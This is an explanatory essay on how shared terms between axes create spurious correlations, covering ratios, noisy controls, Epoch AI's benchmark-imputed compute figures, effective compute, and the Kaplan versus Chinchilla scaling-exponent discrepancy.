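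If a third variable matters, putting all the components into one regression is usually better than dropping one. With babies as the outcome and women and storks as separate explanatory variables, this regression gives the right answer on Neyman's data. But if two components nearly always rise together, the regression can't separate their effects. The model also has to assume the right shape for the relationship. A partial correlation between the two *rates*, controlling for women, is 0.18 instead of zero, because it removes only a straight-line effect of women, and the rates depend on 1/W.

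Pearson had argued that controlling for population should give the same correlation between diseases whether one used numbers of deaths or death rates. *A Study of Index Correlations* (Brown, Greenwood and Wood, 1914) found that the two results sometimes differed a good deal for English districts. In a short list of districts, a single very large one could determine the size and even the sign of the partial correlation between the raw numbers. Across a thousand districts with populations between 1,000 and 10,000, the two methods agreed closely enough to support the same conclusions. Taking logarithms helps by keeping a few very large districts from dominating and by turning proportional relationships into straight lines.

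Going back to the raw quantities does not correct errors in the shared term, as a made-up data set of eight farms shows. Four farms have 4 hectares and four have 64. In each group, two farms produce 1 tonne per hectare and two produce 4, so yield is unrelated to size. Each farmer's estimate of the area is either half or double the true figure, and so is a satellite estimate. Real errors would be smaller, but these keep the arithmetic simple. The farmers' errors and the satellite's errors are unrelated to each other, to the true area and to the yield.

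| True area (hectares) | Farmer's estimate | Satellite estimate | Harvest (tonnes) | Harvest ÷ farmer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 32 | 32 | 256 | 8 |
| 64 | 32 | 128 | 64 | 2 |
| 64 | 128 | 32 | 64 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 128 | 128 | 256 | 2 |

An economist who has only the harvests and the farmers' estimates of area would plot yield against estimated area and find a log-log slope of −0.2, which wrongly implies that small farms are more productive. Plotting harvest against estimated area instead gives a slope of 0.8, which implies that harvests rise less than in proportion to area. This is the same wrong conclusion, because the slope for yield is always one less than the slope for harvest. The area estimate is on only one axis in the second plot, but its errors still flatten the line.

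### Comparing with the null value

Another approach is to keep the ratios and compare the result with the null value instead of zero. Formulas give the null value in simple cases, and simulation can estimate it in others. Weihua An's *Correlation of Ratios or Difference Scores Having Common Terms*, a blog post about a class taught by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, describes a simulation that takes a few lines of code. It draws 50 random whole numbers between 1 and 99 for each of X, Y and Z, then correlates X with Y/X and X/Z with Y/Z. This shows that coupling exists, but the null value depends on the spread of the numbers, which may be very different in the real measurements.

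Shuffling avoids that problem by using the real measurements. The analyst randomly reassigns the values of one raw quantity among the cases, recalculates both axes and records the correlation or slope. Repeating this many times gives the range to expect if that quantity were unrelated to the others. Meteorologists who study turbulence near the ground use this method to measure what they call self-correlation. Both axes of their standard chart of wind against atmospheric stability contain the friction velocity, a measure of the wind's drag on the surface. In stable air, random variation in friction velocity alone can produce a rising trend like the one their theory predicts.

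If we shuffle the eight harvests among the farms and recalculate the yields, the slope averages −1, with a standard deviation of about 0.38. The slope in the original data, −0.2, is about two standard deviations above that average, which is fair evidence that larger farms produce bigger harvests. But this does not test whether larger farms have different *yields*. For that, we need a null in which harvests are proportional to true area and the farmers' estimates of area contain errors. The slope under that null is −0.2, the same as the economist found. Shuffling the harvests can't produce this null because it removes the real connection between harvest and area.

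A simulated null can also include more than its maker intended. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes how critics of the recovery rule generated random scores on the 66-point scale of arm movement, requiring only that nobody got worse and nobody scored above 66. On average, the simulated patients regained half of what they had lost, which the critics put down to mathematical coupling. The paper attributes this result to the two requirements instead, since a patient who starts at 60 can gain at most 6 points, and adds that both requirements are true of real patients. Coupling was not the explanation, but the simulation is still useful as a warning that a proportional pattern needs no special biological mechanism.

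Shuffling is also less reliable for data that rise over time. It destroys the trends along with the connection between the variables, so the shuffled correlations vary too little and the real one looks more remarkable than it is. For example, Yule's correlation between marriages and deaths would easily pass a shuffling test.

### Measuring the shared term twice

The economist could get the right answer with a second estimate of each farm's area. If the economist calculates yield from the farmer's estimate and plots it against the satellite's, the slope is exactly zero. The farmer's errors still make the yields less accurate, but they no longer shift the points horizontally.

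If the true slope were not zero, errors in the satellite's estimates would flatten it on this chart. To correct for this, one can divide the chart's slope by the slope of the farmers' estimates on the satellite's (both in logs), which is 0.8 here. One can also use the two sets of estimates to work out how large the errors are. When two measurements are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, their correlation equals the share of the variance that is real. For the farms this is 0.8, so errors make up 0.2 of the variance. With that share, Blomqvist's formula turns the observed slope of −0.2 into a true slope of zero.

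All of this requires the errors to be independent. If the satellite company had calibrated its software on the farmers' own estimates, both figures would tend to be wrong in the same direction. Swapping one for the other would leave part of the coupling in place, and the high correlation between them would make both look more accurate than they are. In intensive care, doctors can keep the errors independent by calculating oxygen consumption from the gas a patient breathes in and out, so that an error in measuring the heart's output affects only the figure for oxygen delivery.

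### Leaving the shared part out of one axis

If one axis is a total and the other is one of its parts, an analyst can recalculate the total without that part. For example, to find out whether pupils who do well in algebra also do well in the rest of an exam, a teacher can compare their algebra marks with their marks on all the other questions. This requires the separate marks, and it only removes errors that belong to the omitted part. An illness that lowered a pupil's marks on every question would still affect both axes.

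Subtracting the shared part from the whole also changes the question. Prairie and Bird thought it odd to plot liver weight against the weight of the body without its liver when the aim is to learn how liver weight varies with body weight. Their objection is fair for livers, but less so when the aim is to find out whether the part helps predict the rest.

For change scores, leaving out the shared part means plotting the later score against the starting score. As with a ratio and its numerator, the scatter around the fitted line stays the same but r² changes. Starting scores may therefore explain most of the variation in recovery but hardly any of the variation in later scores. It would be a mistake to take the first result as evidence that doctors can predict how patients will end up.

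### Controlling for a noisy measurement

Several of these corrections control for the shared variable, which works only if someone has measured it accurately. *A single determinant for the rate of yeast protein evolution*, by Drummond, Raval and Wilke, examines what happens when the measurement is inaccurate. Biologists had found that "dispensable" genes, which a yeast cell can easily do without, produce proteins that evolve faster. Expression level, the amount a cell uses each gene, might explain this, because heavily used genes tend both to be harder to do without and to evolve slowly. Researchers therefore controlled for expression level, and still found a connection between dispensability and how fast proteins evolve.

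However, measurements of expression level were poor, and figures from different groups correlated at only 0.39 to 0.68. Controlling for a noisy measurement removes only the part of the true influence that the measurement captures, and the rest still affects the other two variables.

Drummond and colleagues assume that expression level is the only thing that dispensability and evolutionary rate have in common. Let e, d and k be the variances of the noise in measured expression, dispensability and evolutionary rate, each divided by the variance of true expression. The partial correlation between dispensability and evolutionary rate, controlling for measured expression, is then

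e / √[(d + e + de)(k + e + ke)]

If expression is measured perfectly, e is zero and so is the partial correlation. If e, d and k are all 1, dispensability and evolutionary rate correlate at 0.5, and controlling for expression lowers this only to 0.33. Measuring dispensability and evolutionary rate more accurately makes the problem worse, since the partial correlation rises to 0.83 if d and k fall to 0.1 and e stays at 1.

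They then chose noise levels that roughly matched the published correlations, and simulated 3,000 genes. The partial correlation was about 0.23, with a very small p-value. An earlier study of real genes had reported 0.24. The partial correlation would therefore look the same if dispensability had no effect of its own, though this doesn't prove that it has none. With 1,000 genes, and d and k equal to 1, noise amounting to only 7 per cent of the variance of true expression is enough for a statistically significant result, and a bigger sample lowers that threshold.

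Controlling for a noisy variable can create a relationship that wasn't there. On the eight farms, the calculated yield is unrelated to the satellite's estimate of area. But if the economist controls for the farmer's estimate, the satellite's estimate has a log-log slope of 0.44. Among farms whose farmers report the same area, a higher satellite estimate suggests that the farmer's estimate is too low, which makes the calculated yield too high. An analyst who controls for the parameter count of AI models also has to ask how accurate the count is.

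Drummond and colleagues recommend running the regression on principal components, which are uncorrelated mixtures of the explanatory variables. This correctly finds a single cause in their demonstration, where measured expression and dispensability have equal amounts of noise. But with the unequal noise levels of their 3,000-gene simulation, a second component would explain about 5 per cent of the variation in evolutionary rate and would look like a second cause.

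Their formula seems more useful than their remedy. With estimates of e, d and k from repeated measurements, the formula gives the partial correlation expected from noise alone, which can serve as the null value. The estimates need care, because two laboratories that grew their yeast under different conditions may get different measurements for the same gene and both be right.

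## Training compute against benchmark scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers plot it against benchmark scores to see how much models improve as developers use more computing power. Many companies don't publish their compute, and some of the estimates used instead are based on benchmark scores. In those cases the scores affect both axes, which should be independent because one describes the training run and the other comes from a test given afterwards.

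### How Epoch AI estimates compute

Many of these charts take their compute figures from Epoch AI, a research institute with a database of more than 3,700 models. The database's documentation, *Estimation*, gives three ways to estimate a model's compute when the developer has not reported it.

One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by how long they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they reached in practice, which is typically 30 to 50 per cent in large training runs. For example, OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At 30 per cent of the chip's top speed of 125 trillion operations a second, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

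Another way to estimate training compute is to calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training data. For most language models, this means multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually involves guessing how busy the chips were. For Meta's Llama 3-70B, Epoch AI used both. Counting operations gave 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the hardware method gave 9.8 × 10²⁴, so it recorded a value in between.

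Neither method uses test scores, so an error in either moves a dot sideways on the chart without moving it up or down. The third method, for models with few published details, does use them:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) that gives the expected score at each level of compute.
3. Read the curve backwards. Find the score of the model with unknown compute on the vertical axis, and read off the compute below that point on the curve.
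4. Repeat for every available benchmark and take the median.

If s is the score and C is the compute, a simple sigmoid is a straight line on a logarithmic scale of odds:

log-odds of s = a + b × log C

Reading it backwards gives

log C = (log-odds of s − a) / b

The result is *imputed compute*, a training compute figure inferred from a model's benchmark scores rather than from its hardware or architecture.

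Newer models tend to need less compute for the same score, so when Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores to find the largest models, it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error it lists is for DeepSeek-V2, which scored well for the small amount of compute it used. Epoch AI estimated its compute at 4.6 times the true figure.

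Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering. It also left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models, because better training methods would have looked like extra compute.

In January 2025, Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute in China and elsewhere, and imputed the compute of 11 models for which it had no figures, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chart plotted compute against release date, so scores did not affect both axes, and adding the 11 models did not noticeably change the conclusions. But Epoch AI tells users to exclude imputed figures from any study of how compute and benchmark scores are related, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

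### What imputed points do to the fit

Suppose a chart has 100 models. If everyone's true compute were known, a line through the points would have an r² of 0.70, so scatter around the line would make up the other 0.30 of the variance in scores. Now suppose an analyst has no compute figures for 30 typical models and imputes them from that line. Those 30 points lie exactly on the line and add no scatter. The scatter falls to 70 per cent of 0.30, or 0.21, and r² rises to 0.79. If p is the fraction of points that are imputed, then

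apparent r² = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − true r²)

The slope stays the same because the best line through the other 70 points also passes through the 30 imputed ones. But the usual formula makes the line look more certain than it is. It gives a standard error about a third smaller than for the 70 models alone, although the imputed values add no information about compute.

Imputed models often score high, which raises r² further. If the 30 imputed models score 1.5 standard deviations above the rest on average, r² reaches 0.86.

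When a model's training compute is imputed from its benchmark score, the error in the imputed figure is a term shared by both axes. If a model scores better than its compute would predict, perhaps because its developer had better data, imputation counts the difference as extra compute and moves the point right until it meets the trend line. On a chart made entirely of imputed points, the null correlation is 1, however much compute the models really used.

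Real charts are less extreme. Because Epoch AI takes a median over several benchmarks, an imputed point can lie some way off the curve for any one of them. Plotting a benchmark that was not used in the imputation also helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that does unusually well on some tests for its compute will probably do well on others too.

### Charts with and without imputed compute

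Epoch AI follows its own advice in its charts. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots compute against scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. MATH Level 5 scores rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter. The accompanying data table leaves compute blank for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which have imputed figures in Epoch AI's list of the largest models.

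The data table covers models released up to October 2024 and gives both a GPQA Diamond score and an independent compute estimate for 20 of them. The calculation below shows how the charts would have changed if they had included the omitted models. It fits a straight line to those 20 models, then adds the four just named and GPT-4 Turbo at their imputed values.

| Models included | Number | Points per tenfold compute | r² |
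|---|---|---|---|
| All with independent estimates | 20 | 11 | 0.38 |
| The same, plus five imputed | 25 | 13 | 0.54 |
| Independent estimates of at least 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 | 4 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus five imputed | 19 | 8 | 0.32 |

Among the larger models, five imputed points double the slope and triple r². All five lie above the line through the 20 independent models, as one would expect when the imputation curves describe only efficient models. Some of the increase might survive if the companies published their true compute, but points placed by their scores can't show that. (Denain's 12 points is well above the 4 in the third row, probably because the published chart includes later models.)

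Other researchers have used the imputed figures. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had people in Britain discuss political issues with different models and measured how far their opinions moved on a 100-point scale. They plotted these shifts against compute and placed GPT-4o at 3.81 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's imputed value. Across all models, persuasion rose by 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute.

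The benchmarks used to impute compute don't include persuasion, so any coupling is indirect. Most of the study's models were open models of known size that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way. Among those models alone, the slope was 1.83 points, so the finding doesn't depend on imputed compute. Among the models that companies had tuned themselves, the slope was 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same assumed compute differed by about three points.

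Compute values imputed from benchmark scores can distort a smaller data set more. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how well models predict future events. They used Epoch AI's compute estimates where available and otherwise made their own with Epoch AI's published methods. More compute went with smaller forecasting errors (a correlation of −0.67), and extending the line suggested that models would match expert human forecasters at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with an interval from 9.7 × 10²⁵ to 8.7 × 10²⁸. But the p-value for the correlation was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so one or two compute values imputed from scores could decide whether it counts as significant.

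### Ordinary errors in compute

Estimates from hardware or from counting can also be badly wrong. Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence label based on a 90 per cent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4, based on secondhand reports about its training, is labelled "speculative".

If compute is on only one axis, these errors flatten the line through regression dilution, which multiplies the slope by the share of the horizontal variance that comes from true differences in compute. For a given error, the line flattens more when the models' true compute varies less. The table applies each error band in turn to every model on the chart, and compares a wide range of models (the standard deviation of true compute is a factor of 10) with a narrow one (a factor of about 3).

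| Label | 90 per cent band | Slope multiplied by (wide range) | Slope multiplied by (narrow range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Likely | 10x | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Speculative | 31x | 0.55 | 0.23 |

The errors multiply r² by the same factors, so a true r² of 0.70 across a wide range of models would appear as 0.38 if every estimate were speculative. Ordinary errors therefore make the link between compute and scores look weaker than it is, while imputation makes it look stronger. A chart that mixes the two kinds of estimate could overstate or understate the link.

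The table assumes that the estimates scatter around the true values. For some speculative entries, the true values may instead scatter around the estimate, because someone estimating with little information picks a typical value. Errors of this kind lower r² but do not flatten the fitted line.

### Effective compute

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. To allow for this, some researchers use *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. If a 2024 training method needs a third of the compute that a 2022 method would have needed for the same score, then 10²⁴ FLOP in 2024 counts as 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 terms. (Hackenburg and colleagues call their horizontal axis effective compute, but the figures for their open models are plain physical compute.)

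The efficiency factor has to come from somewhere, and it usually comes from performance. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then related the score to compute with the equation

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where the logarithm is the natural one, k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the model's training method. Once k is known, subtracting k × log(compute) from a model's capability gives its b.

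That is a reasonable way to estimate efficiency. But it would be circular to calculate each model's effective compute from its b and then plot capability against the result. The log of effective compute is log(compute) + b/k, which equals capability divided by k, so every point would lie on a straight line.

For example, GPT-4o's capability score is 0.17 above GPT-4's. With the paper's average k of 0.168, GPT-4o had about 2.8 times as much effective compute as GPT-4. Its training method was 2.8 times as efficient if it used the same physical compute as GPT-4, and 1.4 times as efficient if it used twice as much. The product of the physical compute ratio and the efficiency ratio is 2.8 in both cases, so effective compute doesn't depend on the physical compute used and is just the capability score in different units.

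Plotting capability against effective compute is not circular if the efficiency factor comes from a source other than the plotted scores, such as an experiment that trains small models with the old and new methods and compares them. Using an average yearly rate of improvement is partly circular, because it makes the horizontal axis depend on release date, though it doesn't force each model onto the line. If the analyst chose the rate to fit the same scores, the chart will also fit those scores better than it would fit scores from new models.

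### Compute and date rise together

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. They designed their method to deal with confounding. The most capable models of each year have generally used both more compute and better training methods than the previous year's, so a simple chart can't show how much each contributed.

To separate them, they estimated k within three families of Meta's models (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). Models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so better methods can't explain why the larger ones do better. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

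This avoids the confounding but depends heavily on 12 models. The yearly gain is about 4 times with k from Llama 2 alone and about 20 times with k from Llama 3.1 alone. Statistical error widens the range to between 1 (no gain) and 50. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 figure as more suspect but gives no strong reason to drop it. It also notes that better methods might change k itself, which would make the gain depend on model size.

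The arithmetic also gives the size of the confounding in an ordinary chart. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, which, with k at 0.168, corresponds to a 26-fold yearly increase in effective compute. If efficiency accounts for a factor of 6, physical compute must have grown about 4.5 times a year, close to the 4.8 times that Epoch AI found for leading language models outside China. A chart of the leading models would therefore show capability rising by 0.55 units for each 4.5-fold increase in compute. Within a single model family, the same increase would add only 0.25 units, so more than half the slope on the chart of leading models comes from other improvements made over the same years.

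Experiments on users have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 professionals to use one of 13 models or no AI. Each year of model progress cut the time they took on a task by about 8 per cent, and Merali attributes 56 per cent of the gains to compute and 44 per cent to better methods. Random assignment makes the comparison between models fair, but the models' compute and release dates were not themselves randomly assigned. If log compute and release date had a correlation of 0.9, a regression on both would give each effect a standard error about 2.3 times as large as if they were uncorrelated. With only 13 models, the 56–44 split is a rough guess.

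The best evidence comes from newer models trained with less compute than older ones. In Epoch AI's GPQA data, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33 per cent, while DeepSeek-V2, released 11 months later, scored 42 per cent with about a twentieth of the compute. Pairs like this help explain why the slope in the third row of the GPQA table was so small. When some newer models in a sample use less compute, confounding with date can hide the effect of compute instead of exaggerating it. More recently, Epoch AI has argued that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, such as coding, because of advances in post-training (training done after the main run).

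A large sample contains many such exceptions. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Its regression controls for release period and developer, so it largely compares models from the same time and the same company. Efficiency rose 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. This is slower than the central Rosetta Stone estimate but well inside its range.

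In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues studied the best scores attainable with a given amount of compute, rather than typical ones. They fitted curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. The old curves still described the upper limit well on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. On some tests, newer methods may therefore have helped typical models catch up with the best more than they raised the best scores.

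### The trend in independent estimates

Scores still rise with compute when the compute figures come from hardware or from counting operations. This is true of the 20 models with GPQA scores and the open models in the persuasion experiments, although the trend is weak among the larger GPQA models. The most precise figure comes from a regression by Mertens and colleagues, who calculated compute from parameters and tokens. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model from 50 per cent accuracy to about 69 per cent.

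Compute accounts for only 32 per cent of the variation in scores across the whole sample, however. Even after adjustment for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency scored as high as those at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times as much compute. An analyst who imputed compute from one benchmark and ignored such differences could therefore give two models with the same compute estimates that differ by a factor of 41.

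The trend is hardest to establish at the frontier, where companies disclose the least. Mertens and colleagues conclude that growth in compute alone can account for the whole rise in the top score in their data, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. They estimate that GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Since Llama 2 70B used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Hackenburg and colleagues list GPT-4.5's parameters and training tokens as unknown and use 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on reports from industry insiders. Epoch AI's imputed figure is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

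If each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, compute would have added 2.9 based on the first figure, 1.9 on the second and 1.5 on the third. The third figure can't be used to settle the question because it depends on an assumed relationship between compute and scores.

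## Model size against training compute

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data. As Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter when it reads a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute in FLOP, then

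C ≈ 6ND

The 6ND approximation is good. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in more detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times that figure.

A chart of model size against compute therefore plots N against a multiple of N × D. When Epoch AI estimates compute by counting operations, any error in the recorded N appears on both axes. Estimating compute from chips and running time keeps those errors off the compute axis, but the axes remain linked because a larger model takes more compute to train on the same data.

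### Charts of released models

Suppose developers chose N and D independently, and the logs of both had equal spreads. By the formula for a factor and its product, N and D would still each grow as C to the power 0.5, and the log of each would have a correlation of 0.71 with log C. A reader of both charts might conclude that developers divide extra compute evenly between larger models and more data, even though they chose each without regard to the other. If model sizes varied more than token counts, the slope for N would be higher than 0.5.

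A chart of tokens per parameter (D/N) against parameters (N) has N on both axes. Even if N and D are independent, the expected slope on log axes is −1, and the correlation is −0.71 when log N and log D have equal spreads. Plotting D/N against compute is safer. N raises compute but lowers D/N, while D raises both, so with equal spreads the two effects cancel and the expected slope is zero.

Hoffmann and colleagues list five large models of the time and their own model, Chinchilla. The last column here follows from the other two.

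| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

For the first five models, the log-log slope of N on 6ND is 0.75 and the correlation is 0.94. The null slope for these spreads is 0.82, so the fit is not strong evidence of a rule about how size grows with compute. The slope is high mainly because most developers used about 300 billion tokens, so nearly all the variation in compute came from size. Leaving out LaMDA raises the slope to 1.1, and adding Chinchilla to the five lowers it to 0.43.

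Plotting N directly against D avoids the shared term. The correlation is 0.39 for the first five models and −0.59 for all six, so there is no sign of a stable rule linking the two.

### Equal-compute experiments

Controlled experiments test how large a model *should* be for a given amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of different sizes within each budget. They trained each model on as many tokens as the budget allowed, so a model twice as large got half as many.

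For each compute budget, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" plotted each model's final loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, against its size. The smallest models did poorly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because they had seen too little text. A parabola fitted to the points gave the size with the lowest loss. On a log-log plot of the best size against compute, the slope was 0.49.

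This is close to the null value of 0.5 for released models, and the axes are again N and C. But that null value depends on how widely developers' choices of N and D vary. In the experiment, the researchers fix C and try many values of N, and the measured loss determines which N goes on the chart.

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the losses shows what the exponent depends on:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

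Here E is the loss that no amount of size or data can remove, and α and β say how fast the other two terms shrink. Substituting D = C/(6N) and finding the lowest loss gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and therefore

best N ∝ C^a, where a = β/(α + β)

The exponent a can be anywhere between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 if α and β are equal, and 0.67 if β is twice α.

Other experiments have found quite different exponents. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), the best model size rose from about 2.5 million parameters at 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to about 700 million at 10¹⁹, a slope of about 0.69. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, list published exponents from 0.36 for a model of text and images to 0.78 for a model of proteins. Coupling would not produce such differences when everyone uses the same formula for compute.

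The best model size for a given compute budget is the one with the lowest loss. An error in estimating it moves a point up or down but not sideways, so it adds scatter without tilting the line. The same error would tilt the line on a chart of tokens per parameter against best size, because the estimated size affects both axes. At a fixed compute budget C, the ratio of tokens D to parameters N equals C/(6N²), so an estimate of N that is 10 per cent too high makes the ratio about 17 per cent too low.

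The range of sizes tried can still bias the result. In noise-free simulations, Czech and colleagues centred the range on the best size at the lowest budget, then let it drift until it was off-centre by a factor of three at the highest. This distorted the exponent, because the fitted parabola is only an approximation and its lowest point shifts with the range. The exponent was correct when the range was off-centre by the same factor at every budget. They found signs of drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

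A chart of measured loss against compute has no shared term. Researchers calculate the loss from the probabilities a model assigns to the words in a text, and neither N nor D enters that calculation. If loss were unrelated to compute, the expected slope would be zero. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell by about 12 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, and coupling can't account for any of that decline.

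### What counts as a parameter

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73 and the best amount of data D as C^0.27. A developer with ten times as much compute should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, which gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for N, so with ten times as much compute, both size and data should grow about 3.2 times.

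They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and Gopher scored 60.0. The result didn't explain why the two groups had reached different exponents.

One reason was that they defined N differently. A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out of N because models of different depths followed a single trend without it. They also left it out of C. Hoffmann and colleagues included it in both.

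Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count N acts like an error that appears on both axes, so it pulls the slope towards 1. The error is largest for small models, because embeddings make up a larger share of their parameters.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, work out the size of the effect. They fitted a formula to the Chinchilla models:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

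where N now excludes embeddings. A model with 1 million other parameters has about 5.7 million in total, while one with 1 billion has about 1.05 billion. Suppose the right number of tokens is proportional to total parameters. Between these two models, the slope is 0.50 if we count everything and 0.57 if we leave the embeddings out of both axes.

Leaving embeddings out of C also changes which model looks best. Doubling N in the small model makes its total size much less than twice as large, but halves the tokens the budget allows. The best model at a low budget therefore has a smaller N and more data. If α and β are both 0.35, this raises the slope between the two sizes from 0.57 to about 0.70.

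Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss formula to simulate 20 models over the range of sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. These runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with embeddings excluded.

Whether embeddings are counted also affects charts whose axes share no variable, such as loss against compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of −0.057 for that chart, while the Chinchilla formula implies one between −0.155 and −0.178. Pearce and Song got −0.066 to −0.069 when they followed Kaplan and colleagues in leaving out embeddings, using smaller models and dropping the constant E from the fitted curve.

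Embeddings are a negligible part of very large models, but mixture-of-experts models raise a similar question because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI counts only these active parameters when it calculates compute. A chart of total parameters against Epoch's compute figures therefore counts every parameter on the vertical axis but only the active ones on the horizontal axis.

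### How training choices changed the exponent

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the Kaplan result and then changed one part of the method at a time. It used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text.

| Method | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
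|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Also counting the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The last layer turns the model's internal calculations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. This takes a lot of computation, whereas looking up an embedding takes almost none. Porian and colleagues suggest that Kaplan and colleagues left the layer out of their compute count because it shared its weights with the embedding table. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest.

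Warmup is the early part of training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long warmup for every model. At low budgets, the best small models needed extra tokens to finish warmup, which made the best size at those budgets come out too small and the line too steep.

On RefinedWeb, correcting the count accounts for 0.13 of the 0.34 total fall. The other changes altered how well the models trained, so they moved the valleys without changing how either axis is defined.

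Pearce and Song attribute more of the gap to counting, partly because they set out to explain an exponent of 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues got that figure by adjusting their first result, 0.88, for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between weight updates. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 when they kept the tuned settings but went back to the old count and the long warmup. Their experiments are better evidence about the original study, because they used about as much compute as Kaplan and colleagues and roughly a thousand times as much as Pearce and Song. Pearce and Song's tiny models isolate the effect of counting more cleanly, because the training runs stayed the same when the count changed.

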